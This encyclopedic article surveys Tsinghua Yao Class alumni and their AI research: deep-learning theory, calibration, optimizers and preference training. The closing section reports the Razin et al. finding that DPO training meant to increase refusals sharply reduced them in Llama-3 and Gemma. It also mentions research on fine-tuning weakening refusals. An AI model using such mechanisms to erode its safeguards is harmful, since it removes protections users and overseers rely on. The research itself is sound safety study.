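# Yao Class alumni in academic AI and machine learning research

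## The Yao Class and its graduates in AI research

The Yao Class is a small, selective undergraduate programme in computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Andrew Yao, who won the 2000 Turing Award for his contributions to the theory of computation, founded it in 2005. It belongs to Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS), which Yao set up in 2011 and still heads. Many of its graduates went into artificial intelligence, and some became prominent academics in the field. Among them, the research of Danqi Chen, Tengyu Ma, Yi Wu and Kaifeng Lyu bears most directly on why neural network training works, how trained systems perform in unfamiliar conditions, and whether they do what people want.

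### Selection and training

Yao was a tenured professor at Princeton when the physicist Chen-Ning Yang telephoned in 2004 and asked him to return to China, which then had almost no research on algorithms and computational complexity. According to *日薪5500元，中国最贵年轻人，挤入一个班* (2026), a Chinese magazine article by 最人物, Yao first meant to train doctoral students, but he found that undergraduate computer science teaching lagged behind what he knew from abroad, so he started with undergraduates instead. He redesigned the courses, interviewed the teachers himself and invited foreign professors to lecture.

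Most students arrive with an olympiad gold medal or a top score in the national university entrance examination. Others are selected in a second round after enrolling at Tsinghua. According to a WeChat account's tally reported in *去年归国的徐梦迪，成了清华姚班班主任* (听雨, 2026), the 2026 intake has about 90 students, of whom about 66 were admitted early through competitions and similar routes and 24 through the second round. One of the intake's four class advisers is the roboticist Mengdi Xu, whose listed research fields include AI safety. She did not attend the Yao Class.

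Under the plan in Tsinghua University's admissions guide, *清华大学 2022 年“姚班”“智班”“量信班”报考指南*, students spend two years on foundations and two on specialised subjects, including theory, security, systems, quantum information and machine intelligence. All core courses are in English. According to Tsinghua's *About Yao Class*, all students start research early through individually tailored "pre-research" programmes, spend time at a university abroad, and work on research projects throughout their final year.

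According to Tsinghua University's 2024 admissions guide for the Yao Class, *2024 年清华学堂计算机科学实验班（姚班）报考指南*, students in the program had published 485 papers as undergraduates by December 2023. A student was the corresponding author or main contributor on 376 of them. Students had also given 152 talks at conferences including FOCS and STOC, the leading meetings in theoretical computer science, and ICML and ICLR, two of the main ones in machine learning.

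*海淀最值钱的“土特产”* (2026), an article in the magazine 凤凰周刊, points out that many alumni who now work on AI began with theoretical subjects that were then far from any product, such as complexity proofs or the mathematics of optimisation. It is hard to tell how much the teaching contributed to these careers, because the class admits students who have already won national and international competitions. A fair test would compare its graduates with equally gifted students who studied elsewhere.

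### How many graduates, and how many professors

Press reports from 2026 differ on the number of graduates. In July, the Taiwanese report *從OpenAI、DeepSeek到AI 北京清華「姚班」專出頂尖人才* (愛傳媒, 2026) and the Sina portal item *清华大学姚班20年培养750人，为何能撑起全球AI半壁江山？* (新浪AI前沿速递, 2026) both put it at about 750. The Sina item also put total admissions at nearly 1,200. In November, 最人物 reported more than 840 graduates and 凤凰周刊 nearly 840.

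The university's 2024 guide gives the most reliable count, 587 graduates in 16 cohorts, the last of which would have graduated in 2023. That is an average of 37 a year, but recent classes are much larger. If a little over 80 students graduated each year after that, the total would have been about 750 after summer 2025 and about 840 after summer 2026. The two press figures are probably from different dates, which would make about 840 the current one.

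Tsinghua University's *IIIS Alumni* puts the number of alumni who teach at universities at "nearly 60". 凤凰周刊 cites institute data from September 2026 that put it at nearly 65, about 35 of them in China. The number for the Yao Class alone is probably lower, because the institute's page covers all IIIS alumni and IIIS also awards doctorates to people who took their first degree elsewhere. Zhixuan Fang, for example, studied physics at Peking University before taking his PhD at IIIS, where he now teaches, according to Tsinghua's faculty pages. The 2024 guide gives a figure of 36, nearly 20 of them at Chinese universities, though the university called this count incomplete.

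### Tengyu Ma and Kaifeng Lyu

Ma graduated from the Yao Class in 2012 and received his doctorate from Princeton in 2017. He worked there with the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora on non-convex optimisation.

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Gradient descent does this by repeatedly making small changes to the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step replaces the weights w with w − η∇L(w), where L(w) is the loss, η is a small step size, and the gradient ∇L(w) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. When the loss is convex, shaped like a single bowl, suitably small steps lead towards the bottom. A neural network's loss has many dips and ridges, so gradient descent could stop at weights that work poorly. In practice it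 usually finds weights that work well, and much of Ma's and Lyu's theoretical work is about why.

On his Stanford University homepage, Ma lists his interests as machine learning, algorithms and their theory, with topics including deep learning, reinforcement learning, foundation models, robustness and non-convex optimisation. A robust model still performs well when inputs or conditions differ from those in training. For example, a model that reads X-rays well at one hospital should still read them well at another with a different scanner. Ma has also worked on safety in a narrow, technical sense. His page in the dblp bibliography, *Tengyu Ma 0001*, includes two joint papers from 2021 on safe reinforcement learning, one of which aims for zero safety violations during training. The page title has a number because dblp distinguishes five researchers called Tengyu Ma, one of them at Meta, and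 a careless search will mix their papers.

Alongside his work at Stanford, Ma co-founded Voyage AI, which built models that find the documents relevant to a question. The database company MongoDB bought it in February 2025, and Ma later became MongoDB's chief AI scientist, according to his AI Engineer conference biography, *Tengyu Ma*. He favors this kind of search partly because it gives companies more control over their data. A company could instead put its documents into a model by fine-tuning, which means further training an already trained model on a smaller, specific dataset. Ma argues that this makes it harder to delete data and control who may see it, whereas documents kept outside the model remain subject to the company's ordinary permissions. Giving the model whole document collections with every question avoids that problem but costs more.

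Lyu later followed the same path, graduating from the Yao Class in 2019 and going to Princeton for a PhD under Arora. IIIS announced that he would join as an assistant professor in autumn 2025. His Tsinghua University profile lists his primary interests as machine learning theory, AI safety and alignment, and optimisation. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers and users intend, which includes declining harmful requests. His papers on how fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals combine his interests in theory and safety.

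### Danqi Chen

Chen graduated from the Yao Class in the same year as Ma and earned her doctorate at Stanford in 2018. Her advisor was Christopher Manning, a leading figure in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Her early papers were on parsing (working out the grammatical structure of a sentence) and on answering questions from large collections of text. She later worked on retrieval, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, and on training language models.

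Chen is now an associate professor at Princeton, where she co-leads the natural language processing group and is an associate director of Princeton Language and Intelligence. She spent the 2025–26 academic year on the technical staff of Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, and had previously spent time at Facebook AI Research and Google DeepMind. The student dissertations she lists in *Lab* reflect the range of her research and include work on retrieval (Zexuan Zhong, 2024), the training of open language models (Mengzhou Xia, 2025) and the selection of training data (Alexander Wettig, 2026).

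Her group also works on interpretability, the study of which computations inside a network produce its behaviour. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), Adithya Bhaskar, Wettig, Dan Friedman and Chen treated a language model as a graph of components and used gradient descent to learn which connections they could cut while keeping its answers on a given task nearly the same. The remaining connections form a "circuit", a small part of the network that accounts for its behaviour on that task. Friedman completed a thesis on algorithmic interpretability in 2025 and has since joined Apple. Bhaskar is still a doctoral student in the group.

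### Yi Wu

Wu graduated in 2014 and earned his PhD at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook and one of the best-known academics to warn about AI escaping human control. He interned at ByteDance from 2016, accepted a faculty post at Tsinghua in October 2018, and worked full-time at OpenAI from 2019 to 2020. In KrASIA's late 2025 interview *What will define AI?*, he said he returned to China because of the opportunities he saw there and because he felt there was a ceiling for Chinese professionals in the United States.

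Wu is an assistant professor at IIIS and heads AReaL, a reinforcement learning system. The project grew out of Prosocial Intelligence, a company his team founded in 2023, and the financial technology company Ant Group is a partner in it. Wu keeps the team very small, with six members at the time of the interview, and wants the people who design algorithms to build the infrastructure as well.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earns more reward becomes more likely. The system chooses each action using a rule called its policy. In the systems Wu works on, the policy is a neural network, and for a language model the next action is the next word. Wu compares the process to tutoring. The prompts are the problems a teacher sets, exploration is the student's attempt to solve them, and the reward model, which scores the result, is the teacher's feedback.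 He now considers the prompts the most important of the three, because a student gives up on problems that are too hard and learns nothing from easy ones. He prefers reinforcement learning to supervised learning, where people show the system what to do. He argues that nobody can give instructions for ten hours straight and that a system that only memorises examples handles new ones badly.

Wu expects people's commands to become simpler and vaguer while AI systems carry out longer tasks, at first on computers and eventually as robots. In his example, a household robot's owner mentions a lost power bank, and the robot looks for it based on the owner's habits. He told KrASIA that he is focusing on stabilising long-duration reasoning before combining it with physical control. Alignment would matter a good deal in such a future, because vaguer commands make the result depend more on whether the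 system correctly guesses what the person meant.

### Other university careers, and the move to industry

Tsinghua University's 2024 admissions guide lists other graduates in university posts. The table gives the posts they held then, and some graduates may have moved since.

| Graduate | Left the Yao Class | Doctorate | Post in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rong Ge | 2008 | Princeton, 2012 | Associate professor, Duke |
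| Shi Li | 2008 | Princeton, 2012 | Professor, Nanjing University |
| Zhihao Jia | 2013 | Stanford, 2020 | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon |
| Yuanzhi Li | 2014 | Princeton, 2018 | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon |
| Jiajun Wu | 2014 | MIT, 2019 | Assistant professor, Stanford |
| Tongyang Li | 2015 | Maryland, 2020 | Assistant professor, Peking University |

Ge, Ma, Shi Li and Yuanzhi Li all took their doctorates at Princeton, Yao's former university. Ma has since written papers with Ge on tensor decompositions and with Yuanzhi Li on two-layer networks. Ge, Ma, Chen and Yuanzhi Li have each won a Sloan fellowship, an American award for early-career researchers. Tsinghua University counts five Sloan fellows among the alumni.

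A university post is no longer the obvious choice for graduates with strong research records. Lijie Chen, who entered the class in 2013, stepped away from an assistant professorship at Berkeley around the end of 2025 to work on mathematical reasoning at OpenAI. At about the same time, Shunyu Yao, who entered in 2015, left OpenAI after nearly two years to become chief AI scientist at the Chinese technology company Tencent. He returned to lecture to the class in November 2026. More than half of all Yao Class graduates now choose to work in China, according to the institute's data in 凤凰周刊, although the class once had a reputation for sending its students abroad permanently.

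Press lists of alumni in industry are not always accurate. Yang Zhilin, the founder of the AI company Moonshot AI, studied in Tsinghua's ordinary computer science department, according to 最人物, but 愛傳媒 includes Yang among the Yao Class alumni. The mistake is easy to make because the IIIS faculty pages list Yang as an assistant professor.

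## Theory of deep learning, robustness and calibrated confidence

### Losses without false valleys

Gradient descent could get stuck at a spurious local minimum, a point where the loss is lower than everywhere nearby but not the lowest overall. Some losses have several local minima but no spurious ones, because the loss is equally low at all of them.

The function f(x) = (x² − 1)²/4 is a small example with a single weight, x. Its slope, x³ − x, is zero at −1, 0 and 1. Its second derivative, 3x² − 1, is −1 at 0, so 0 is a local maximum. It is 2 at −1 and 1, so both are local minima. They are also global minima, because f is 0 at both and never negative. With small enough steps, gradient descent converges to one of them from any starting point except 0.

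Rong Ge and Tengyu Ma, with Jason D. Lee, proved in *Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum* (2016) that a much larger problem has the same property. Matrix completion means filling in a table from a sample of its entries, as a recommender system does when it predicts ratings. This is possible only if the table has a simple structure, so the theorem concerns a d × d table M of low rank r, meaning that a few hidden factors determine all its entries. The algorithm looks for a d × r matrix X such that XXᵀ matches M, and the loss is half the sum of squared errors on the visible entries. For a 1 × 1 table whose entry is 1, this loss is (1 − x²)²/2, twice the function above.

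The theorem needs several assumptions. M must be symmetric and of the form ZZᵀ. Each entry must be visible independently with probability p, where p is at least a polynomial in r, log d and two constants, divided by d. No row of Z may be much longer than the others, because M could then hold all its information in a few entries, which a random sample would probably miss. The largest and smallest singular values of Z, which measure how strong its factors are, must be within a constant multiple of each other. The loss must also include a penalty on long rows of X. Under these conditions, every local minimum recovers M exactly, and gradient descent from a random start converges to a local minimum with probability 1.

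The proof is short when r = 1, all entries are visible and M = zzᵀ for a vector z of length 1. At a local minimum x, the slope is zero in every direction and the curvature is nowhere negative. Zero slope along x gives ⟨x,z⟩² = ‖x‖⁴, where ⟨x,z⟩ measures how much x and z overlap. Non-negative curvature along z gives ‖x‖² + 2⟨x,z⟩² ≥ 1. Since ⟨x,z⟩² cannot exceed ‖x‖², ‖x‖² is at least 1/3 and the overlap is not zero. Zero slope along z gives ⟨x,z⟩(1 − ‖x‖²) = 0, so x has length 1, and by the first equation x is z or −z. Every step uses only sums over table entries, so a large random sample of entries gives almost the same inequalities. The textbook proof uses eigenvectors and fails when entries are missing.

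This does not carry over to deep networks in general. The argument depends on one particular loss, and Ge and colleagues could list only a few other problems with similar guarantees. Even matrix completion can lose the property when the assumptions fail. *Factorization Approach for Low-complexity Matrix Completion Problems* (2021) starts from a problem with exponentially many exact solutions. A tiny change to the target leaves only one exact solution, up to sign, and turns the others into spurious minima.

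### Which solution training picks

Other researchers have proved by different means that gradient descent can fit the training data when a network is very wide. Fitting the data doesn't by itself explain why a network works on new examples, because a large network can fit the same data in many ways and only some of them generalize. Gradient descent seems to favor certain solutions even though no term in the loss function rewards them, which theorists call implicit bias.

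*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) identified one such bias. Kaifeng Lyu, the first author, wrote the paper at IIIS with Jian Li. It covers networks that sort each input x into one of two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, by the sign of their output f(θ;x), where θ is the network's weights. The product y·f(θ;x) is positive when the network classifies x correctly, and large when it does so by a wide margin.

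The networks must be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. Networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, are homogeneous if they have no bias terms (constants added at each layer), and L is then the number of layers. Scaling up the weights of such a network can increase the margin without changing any classification. Lyu and Li therefore studied the normalized margin, the smallest y·f(θ;x) over the training set divided by ‖θ‖^L, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. For example, if L = 2, the smallest product is 8 and ‖θ‖ = 2, the normalized margin is 8/2² = 2. Doubling the weights raises the product to 32 and the length to 4, so the normalized margin is still 32/4² = 2.

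The loss must also have an exponential tail, as the standard classification losses do, and at some point in training it must fall low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. Lyu and Li proved that from then on, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases. For the exponential loss, which sums e^(−y·f(θ;x)) over the examples, the smoothed version is log(1/loss)/‖θ‖^L. The examples with the smallest values of y·f(θ;x) dominate that sum, so lowering the loss mostly means increasing those values. The loss tends to zero, the weights grow without limit, and the smoothed margin converges to the normalized margin.

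The paper's title is slightly stronger than its theorem. The direction of the weights approaches a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the margin-maximization problem. Every optimal solution satisfies the KKT conditions, but in a deep network other points can too, and Lyu and Li note that it is easy to construct cases where gradient descent does not reach the largest margin. For ReLU networks, the result also assumes gradient flow, an idealized training process with infinitely small steps, because the version for ordinary gradient descent requires smooth networks.

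A larger normalized margin should make a network more robust, because dividing it by a measure of the network's sensitivity gives the minimum distance a training example must move before its classification changes. In experiments on images of handwritten digits, the normalized margin kept growing long after the network had fitted the data, but reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought it to about 0.0012. Robustness to small changes in the input also improved on both training and test images.

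### Grokking

Training for much longer can lead to grokking, in which a network that has memorized its training examples but does no better than chance on new ones suddenly gets the new ones right. Lyu and Jikai Jin, as joint first authors, and their colleagues reproduced this in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) with a two-layer network that learned to add numbers modulo 97 from 40% of all possible pairs. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, but test accuracy stayed near chance for about ten times as long before jumping to 100%.

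Their explanation involves two successive biases. Training starts from weights of a large scale α, which weight decay of strength λ shrinks roughly as αe^(−λt). While the weights are large, a tiny change in their direction is enough to fit the data, so the network behaves like a linear model built on the features it had at the start, which may be useless for new examples. By time t = (log α)/λ, the scale has fallen to about 1. Small changes of direction are then no longer enough, and training moves towards a solution with small weights and a large margin. Lyu and colleagues proved that this switch is sharp for large α.

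In one example, on matrix completion, the researchers trained a model on 5% of the entries of a 97 × 97 multiplication table. The model fitted these entries in about 10 steps, and the theory predicts that in this phase it fills every unseen entry with zero. Its error on the unseen entries dropped only after about a million steps.

The late solution can be worse than the early one. On data built to suit the early bias, test accuracy started at 100% and later fell to nearly 50%, which the researchers called "misgrokking". Longer training therefore helps only when the late bias suits the task. The theory explains grokking caused by large initial weights combined with small weight decay, but there may be other causes.

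### How fine-tuning can damage robustness

A large margin protects against small changes to an input, but inputs to deployed models often change more, as when satellite images come from a different continent. Many developers start from a pretrained network whose lower layers turn an image into a list of useful numbers, called features. They add a new final layer, the head, which turns the features into an answer. They can then train only the head, which is called linear probing, or fine-tune all the weights.

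Fine-tuning usually gives better results on the kind of data used for training, but Kumar, Raghunathan, Ma and colleagues found in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) that it often gives worse results on other data.

A model with two inputs illustrates the mechanism. Suppose the right answer is x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has already produced exactly that feature. The head multiplies the feature by a number v, which starts at 0, and x₂ is 0 in all the training data. Linear probing raises v to 1, which makes the model correct for all inputs. Fine-tuning changes v and the feature at the same time. The feature's weight on x₁ grows, but its weight on x₂ receives no gradient and stays at 1. With very small steps, training ends at v ≈ 0.79 and an x₁ weight of about 1.27. Their product is 1, so the model fits the training data, but it now computes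 x₁ + 0.79x₂, which is wrong whenever x₂ is not 0.

The remedy is to do linear probing before fine-tuning. In the example, v reaches 1 during linear probing, which brings the error to zero, so fine-tuning does not distort the features. Developers already used this two-step method occasionally, but not for robustness.

Kumar and colleagues tested all three methods on ten shifts between training and test data. In one, the models trained on satellite images of North America and then classified images of Africa and Europe. In another, they trained on sketches and then classified photographs, clip art and paintings of the same kinds of objects. In a third, the bears were black bears and sloth bears in the training data, and brown bears and polar bears in the test data. The shift to CIFAR-10.1 was deliberately mild, using a new test set collected in nearly the same way as the original.

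| Method | Average, same kind of data | Average, ten shifts | Sketches to other styles | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% | 55.5% | 92.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% | 79.7% | 82.7% |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% | 80.7% | 93.5% |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts and lost on the two mildest. The two-step method matched or beat both on all ten, within measurement error.

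The evidence that the two-step method works is stronger than the evidence for exactly why it works. The theory predicts that fine-tuning moves the features of familiar examples more than those of unfamiliar ones, but on the animal images it moved them only about 13% more. The two-step method moved both sets of features about one-twentieth as far as fine-tuning did, which fits the theory better. Fine-tuning was still less accurate (61.3% against 67.1%) when the researchers stopped it at the best point for the shifted data, so overfitting does not explain the gap. The proofs cover only two-layer linear networks, and fine-tuning can do better when the pretrained features are poor.

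These were image models from 2020 and 2021. A similar concern later arose with language models, because fine-tuning them on a narrow dataset can also damage behavior they already had. Lyu has studied how they can stop refusing requests they used to refuse.

### Teaching a model to state its confidence

No training method makes a model right about everything, so it helps if its answers show how likely they are to be wrong. Someone who reads that a diagnosis has a 60% chance of being correct can plan for the 40% chance that it is wrong. A model is calibrated if the claims it gives a 60% chance turn out to be true 60% of the time. Calibration is easy to check for single answers but harder for a whole paragraph, which may contain many claims with different degrees of certainty.

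*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids the difficulty by scoring readers' predictions. It defines a model as calibrated if people who read its text and then answer related questions make calibrated predictions. Ma was the third of the paper's four authors.

They trained Llama 2 7B, an open language model from 2023, in two steps. First they had it write several paragraphs on the same topic, and another language model merged these into a single paragraph with confidence statements. A claim that appeared in 90% of the drafts would get a confidence of about 90%. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on these summaries taught it to include similar confidence statements in its own writing.

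The second step was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. The model wrote a paragraph about the subject of a trivia question. A second trained model, acting as the reader, used the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. This reward favours honesty because overclaiming and excessive hedging both lower the average reward. For example, if an answer is right 70% of the time, the average reward for a stated probability p is 0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.7.

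To measure calibration, Band and colleagues grouped predictions by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were correct. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size. If a reader is 80% confident in a group of answers and 60% of them are right, the gap is 0.2. The comparison model was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers only.

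| Test | Accuracy, trained for correctness | Accuracy, trained for calibration | Calibration error, trained for correctness | Calibration error, trained for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, simulated readers | 63.3% | 64.7% | 0.367 | 0.108 |
| Trivia, human readers | 59.6% | 60.1% | 0.404 | 0.116 |
| Science exam questions | 56.1% | 56.9% | 0.439 | 0.213 |
| Biomedical questions | 38.0% | 38.9% | 0.620 | 0.342 |
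| Biographies | 39.9% | 46.8% | 0.601 | 0.266 |

The comparison model's text contained little or no hedging, so readers took everything as certain, and its calibration error was almost exactly its share of wrong answers (for example, 0.367 when 63.3% of answers were right). That makes it easy to beat on calibration. The same Llama model after the first step alone is a harder comparison, with an error of 0.166 on the trivia questions with simulated readers. Reinforcement learning cut this to 0.108 and also raised accuracy. GPT-4, a far more knowledgeable model, had an error of 0.212 when the researchers only prompted it to state its uncertainty.

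The model was trained only on trivia, so the last three rows show that some of the skill transferred, but the errors there are still large. Accuracy on biographies rose partly because the claims were vaguer and so easier to get right. The human readers were also told to ignore what they already knew, which real users would not do. Llama 2's accuracy is now only of historical interest, but the reward does not depend on that model. Using the reward requires access to the model's weights, and it works best with percentages, because people may interpret phrases like "fairly sure" differently.

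### Sophia and its re-test

Ma's group also used optimization theory to try to make training cheaper. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, and most developers of language models used Adam or its variant AdamW. *Sophia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), with Ma as last author, proposed a new optimizer to replace them in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

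They started from the fact that a loss can be steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. Plain gradient descent needs small steps to stay stable in the steep directions, so it moves slowly along the flat ones. Adam takes steps of similar size in all directions, which is also slow where the loss is flat. Newton's method, a classical alternative, divides the slope by the curvature and so takes longer steps where the loss is flat, but it can move uphill where the curvature is negative. On f(x) = (x² − 1)²/4, a Newton step from x = 0.1 lands at about −0.002, close to the local maximum at 0.

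Sophia divides a running average of the gradient by an estimate of the curvature, then caps the size of each update. Where the estimated curvature is negative, it instead takes a fixed-size step downhill, so from x = 0.1 it would move towards the minimum at 1. It estimates curvature only once every ten steps, which adds about 5% to the computation. Liu and colleagues reported that Sophia needed half as many steps as AdamW to reach the same loss on models with 125 million to 1.5 billion weights.

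Early outside tests were less encouraging. *No Train No Gain* (2023) tested Sophia and another new optimizer, Lion, on the older language models BERT and T5. Simply swapping either optimizer into existing training code caused numerical failures on BERT. On T5, training diverged at higher learning rates or gave poor results until the researchers made further adjustments.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) was the more thorough re-test. Three of its four authors, including Ma, had also worked on Sophia. It compared AdamW with ten other optimizers, each tuned separately and judged only at the end of training. Many earlier papers had compared a new optimizer with an AdamW recipe taken from GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights, a gain as large as most of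 the improvements claimed for new optimizers.

No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The best ones, such as Muon and SOAP, treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of scaling each weight separately. Their advantage shrank to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion weights, and at that size they no longer improved scores on standard benchmarks.

Sophia gave no significant speed-up on models below 500 million weights. Wen and colleagues traced the difference to the original code, which did not fully shuffle the training data. In that setting, AdamW worked best with a much lower learning rate than it can use on properly shuffled data. The 2023 team had tuned AdamW fairly, but the incomplete shuffling limited its performance. The re-test did not include Sophia at 1.2 billion weights, so it leaves open the 2023 claim that Sophia's advantage grows with model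 size.

Muon has had the most practical success of the optimizers in the comparison, and Moonshot AI used a variant of it to train Kimi K2. Whether it saves much compute at that scale is uncertain. Wen and colleagues extrapolated from their own runs that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a model with 7 billion weights and a standard amount of data, but the largest model they trained had only 1.2 billion weights.

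## Training language models on preferences and preserving refusals

### Reward models and PPO

People find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers use such choices to train language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers, trained a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer, and then used PPO to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

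Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. If r(x,y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers answer y_w to y_l is σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 for y_w gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability of the choices people made.

The reward model's scores are reliable only for text similar to its training data. PPO therefore maximizes the score minus a penalty, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y to prompt x. π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference model.

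### DPO

PPO takes a lot of memory and computation because it keeps several networks loaded and generates new answers throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced a method that skips both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Christopher Manning, Chen's doctoral adviser, was one of its six authors.

They started from a known result. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty is π_ref(y|x)·e^(r(x,y)/β), divided by a number Z(x) that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Z(x) is very hard to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss for one pair:

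L_DPO = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

DPO rewards an answer for becoming more likely than it was under the reference model, however likely it was to begin with. When training starts, the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. Rafailov and colleagues found that, on models with up to 6 billion weights, DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of a text and matched or beat it at summarizing and answering single messages.

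### SimPO

DPO's reward compares the model being trained with a fixed reference model, but only the trained model writes answers after training. The reward can therefore rank two answers differently from the trained model's own probabilities. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found that among the training pairs DPO's reward ranked correctly, the trained model gave the preferred answer a lower average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) than the rejected one almost half the time. Chen was the last author, and Mengzhou Xia, then her doctoral student, was joint first author with Yu Meng.

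SimPO uses that average as the reward and drops the reference model:

L_SimPO = −log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ)

|y| is the number of tokens in an answer. Dividing by it matters because every extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability. An answer of 10 tokens with a total of −20 averages −2, while one of 30 tokens with a total of −45 averages −1.5 and so gets the higher reward. The target margin γ asks the preferred answer to win by a certain amount.

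Meng and colleagues tested SimPO on two families of models. Both benchmarks measured how often GPT-4 Turbo rated the trained model's answer above one from a version of GPT-4. The AlpacaEval 2 figures correct for the judge's tendency to favor long answers.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1% | 21.5% | 10.4% | 16.6% |
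| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 26.8% | 32.1% | 16.3% | 21.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2% | 22.0% | 15.9% | 23.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 40.3% | 44.7% | 32.6% | 33.8% |

SimPO's largest gains over DPO were 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard. Most of the benefit came from averaging over length. Without it, the Mistral base model's AlpacaEval score fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and its answers became long and repetitive. Without the margin, the score fell to 16.8%. Part of SimPO's lead may be due to tuning, because the search ranges allowed 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO but only three values of β for DPO.

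Meng and colleagues acknowledge several limits of SimPO. They offer little theory for why the method works, and developers must tune γ by hand. Without a reference model, a model can reach a low loss while its writing gets worse, though they did not see this with proper tuning. The loss doesn't address safety or honesty, and the training data was mostly about helpfulness. The instruction-tuned Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 68.7% to 50.7% with SimPO and to 49.8% with DPO. One explanation they suggest is that training can widen the gap in likelihood between two answers without making the better one more likely.

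### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can improve while both answers become less likely. Suppose both start with a log-probability of −10, and after some training the preferred answer is at −12 and the rejected one at −16. With β = 0.1, the number inside σ is 0.1 × (−2 + 6) = 0.4, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.513. But the preferred answer is now only about 0.14 times (e^(−2)) as likely as before. The lost probability has gone to other answers, which do not appear in the loss.

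Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement. Chen was the fourth of six authors. Displacement is harmless if the probability goes to answers that mean the same thing, but they showed it can go to answers with the opposite meaning. In one experiment, they used DPO to train OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never" in reply to a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely.

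They then tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and another model labeled them as refusals or not, with refusals always preferred over non-refusals. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so a reward model picked the better one. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training requests, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on requests held back for testing. The training had no goal other than refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the result.

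Razin and colleagues traced the problem to pairs of answers that the model represents in similar ways. At each token, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding. If two answers have similar embeddings, training that makes one less likely tends to make the other less likely too. The shift toward opposite meanings has a related cause. Training moves the model along the difference between its output vectors for "No" and "Never". Subtracting one vector from the other removes much of what they share, here the negative meaning, and the remaining direction can favor "Yes".

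They measure this similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, ⟨H⁺,H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖², where H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the embeddings over the preferred and rejected answers. The score is 0 if the sums are identical and strongly negative if they have nothing in common. The theory behind it makes the simplifying assumption that training can adjust the embeddings freely, but the score also predicted results on real models. Among groups of 512 pairs from a standard preference dataset, those with higher scores had larger falls in the preferred answers' probability. The number of differences in wording did not predict these falls.

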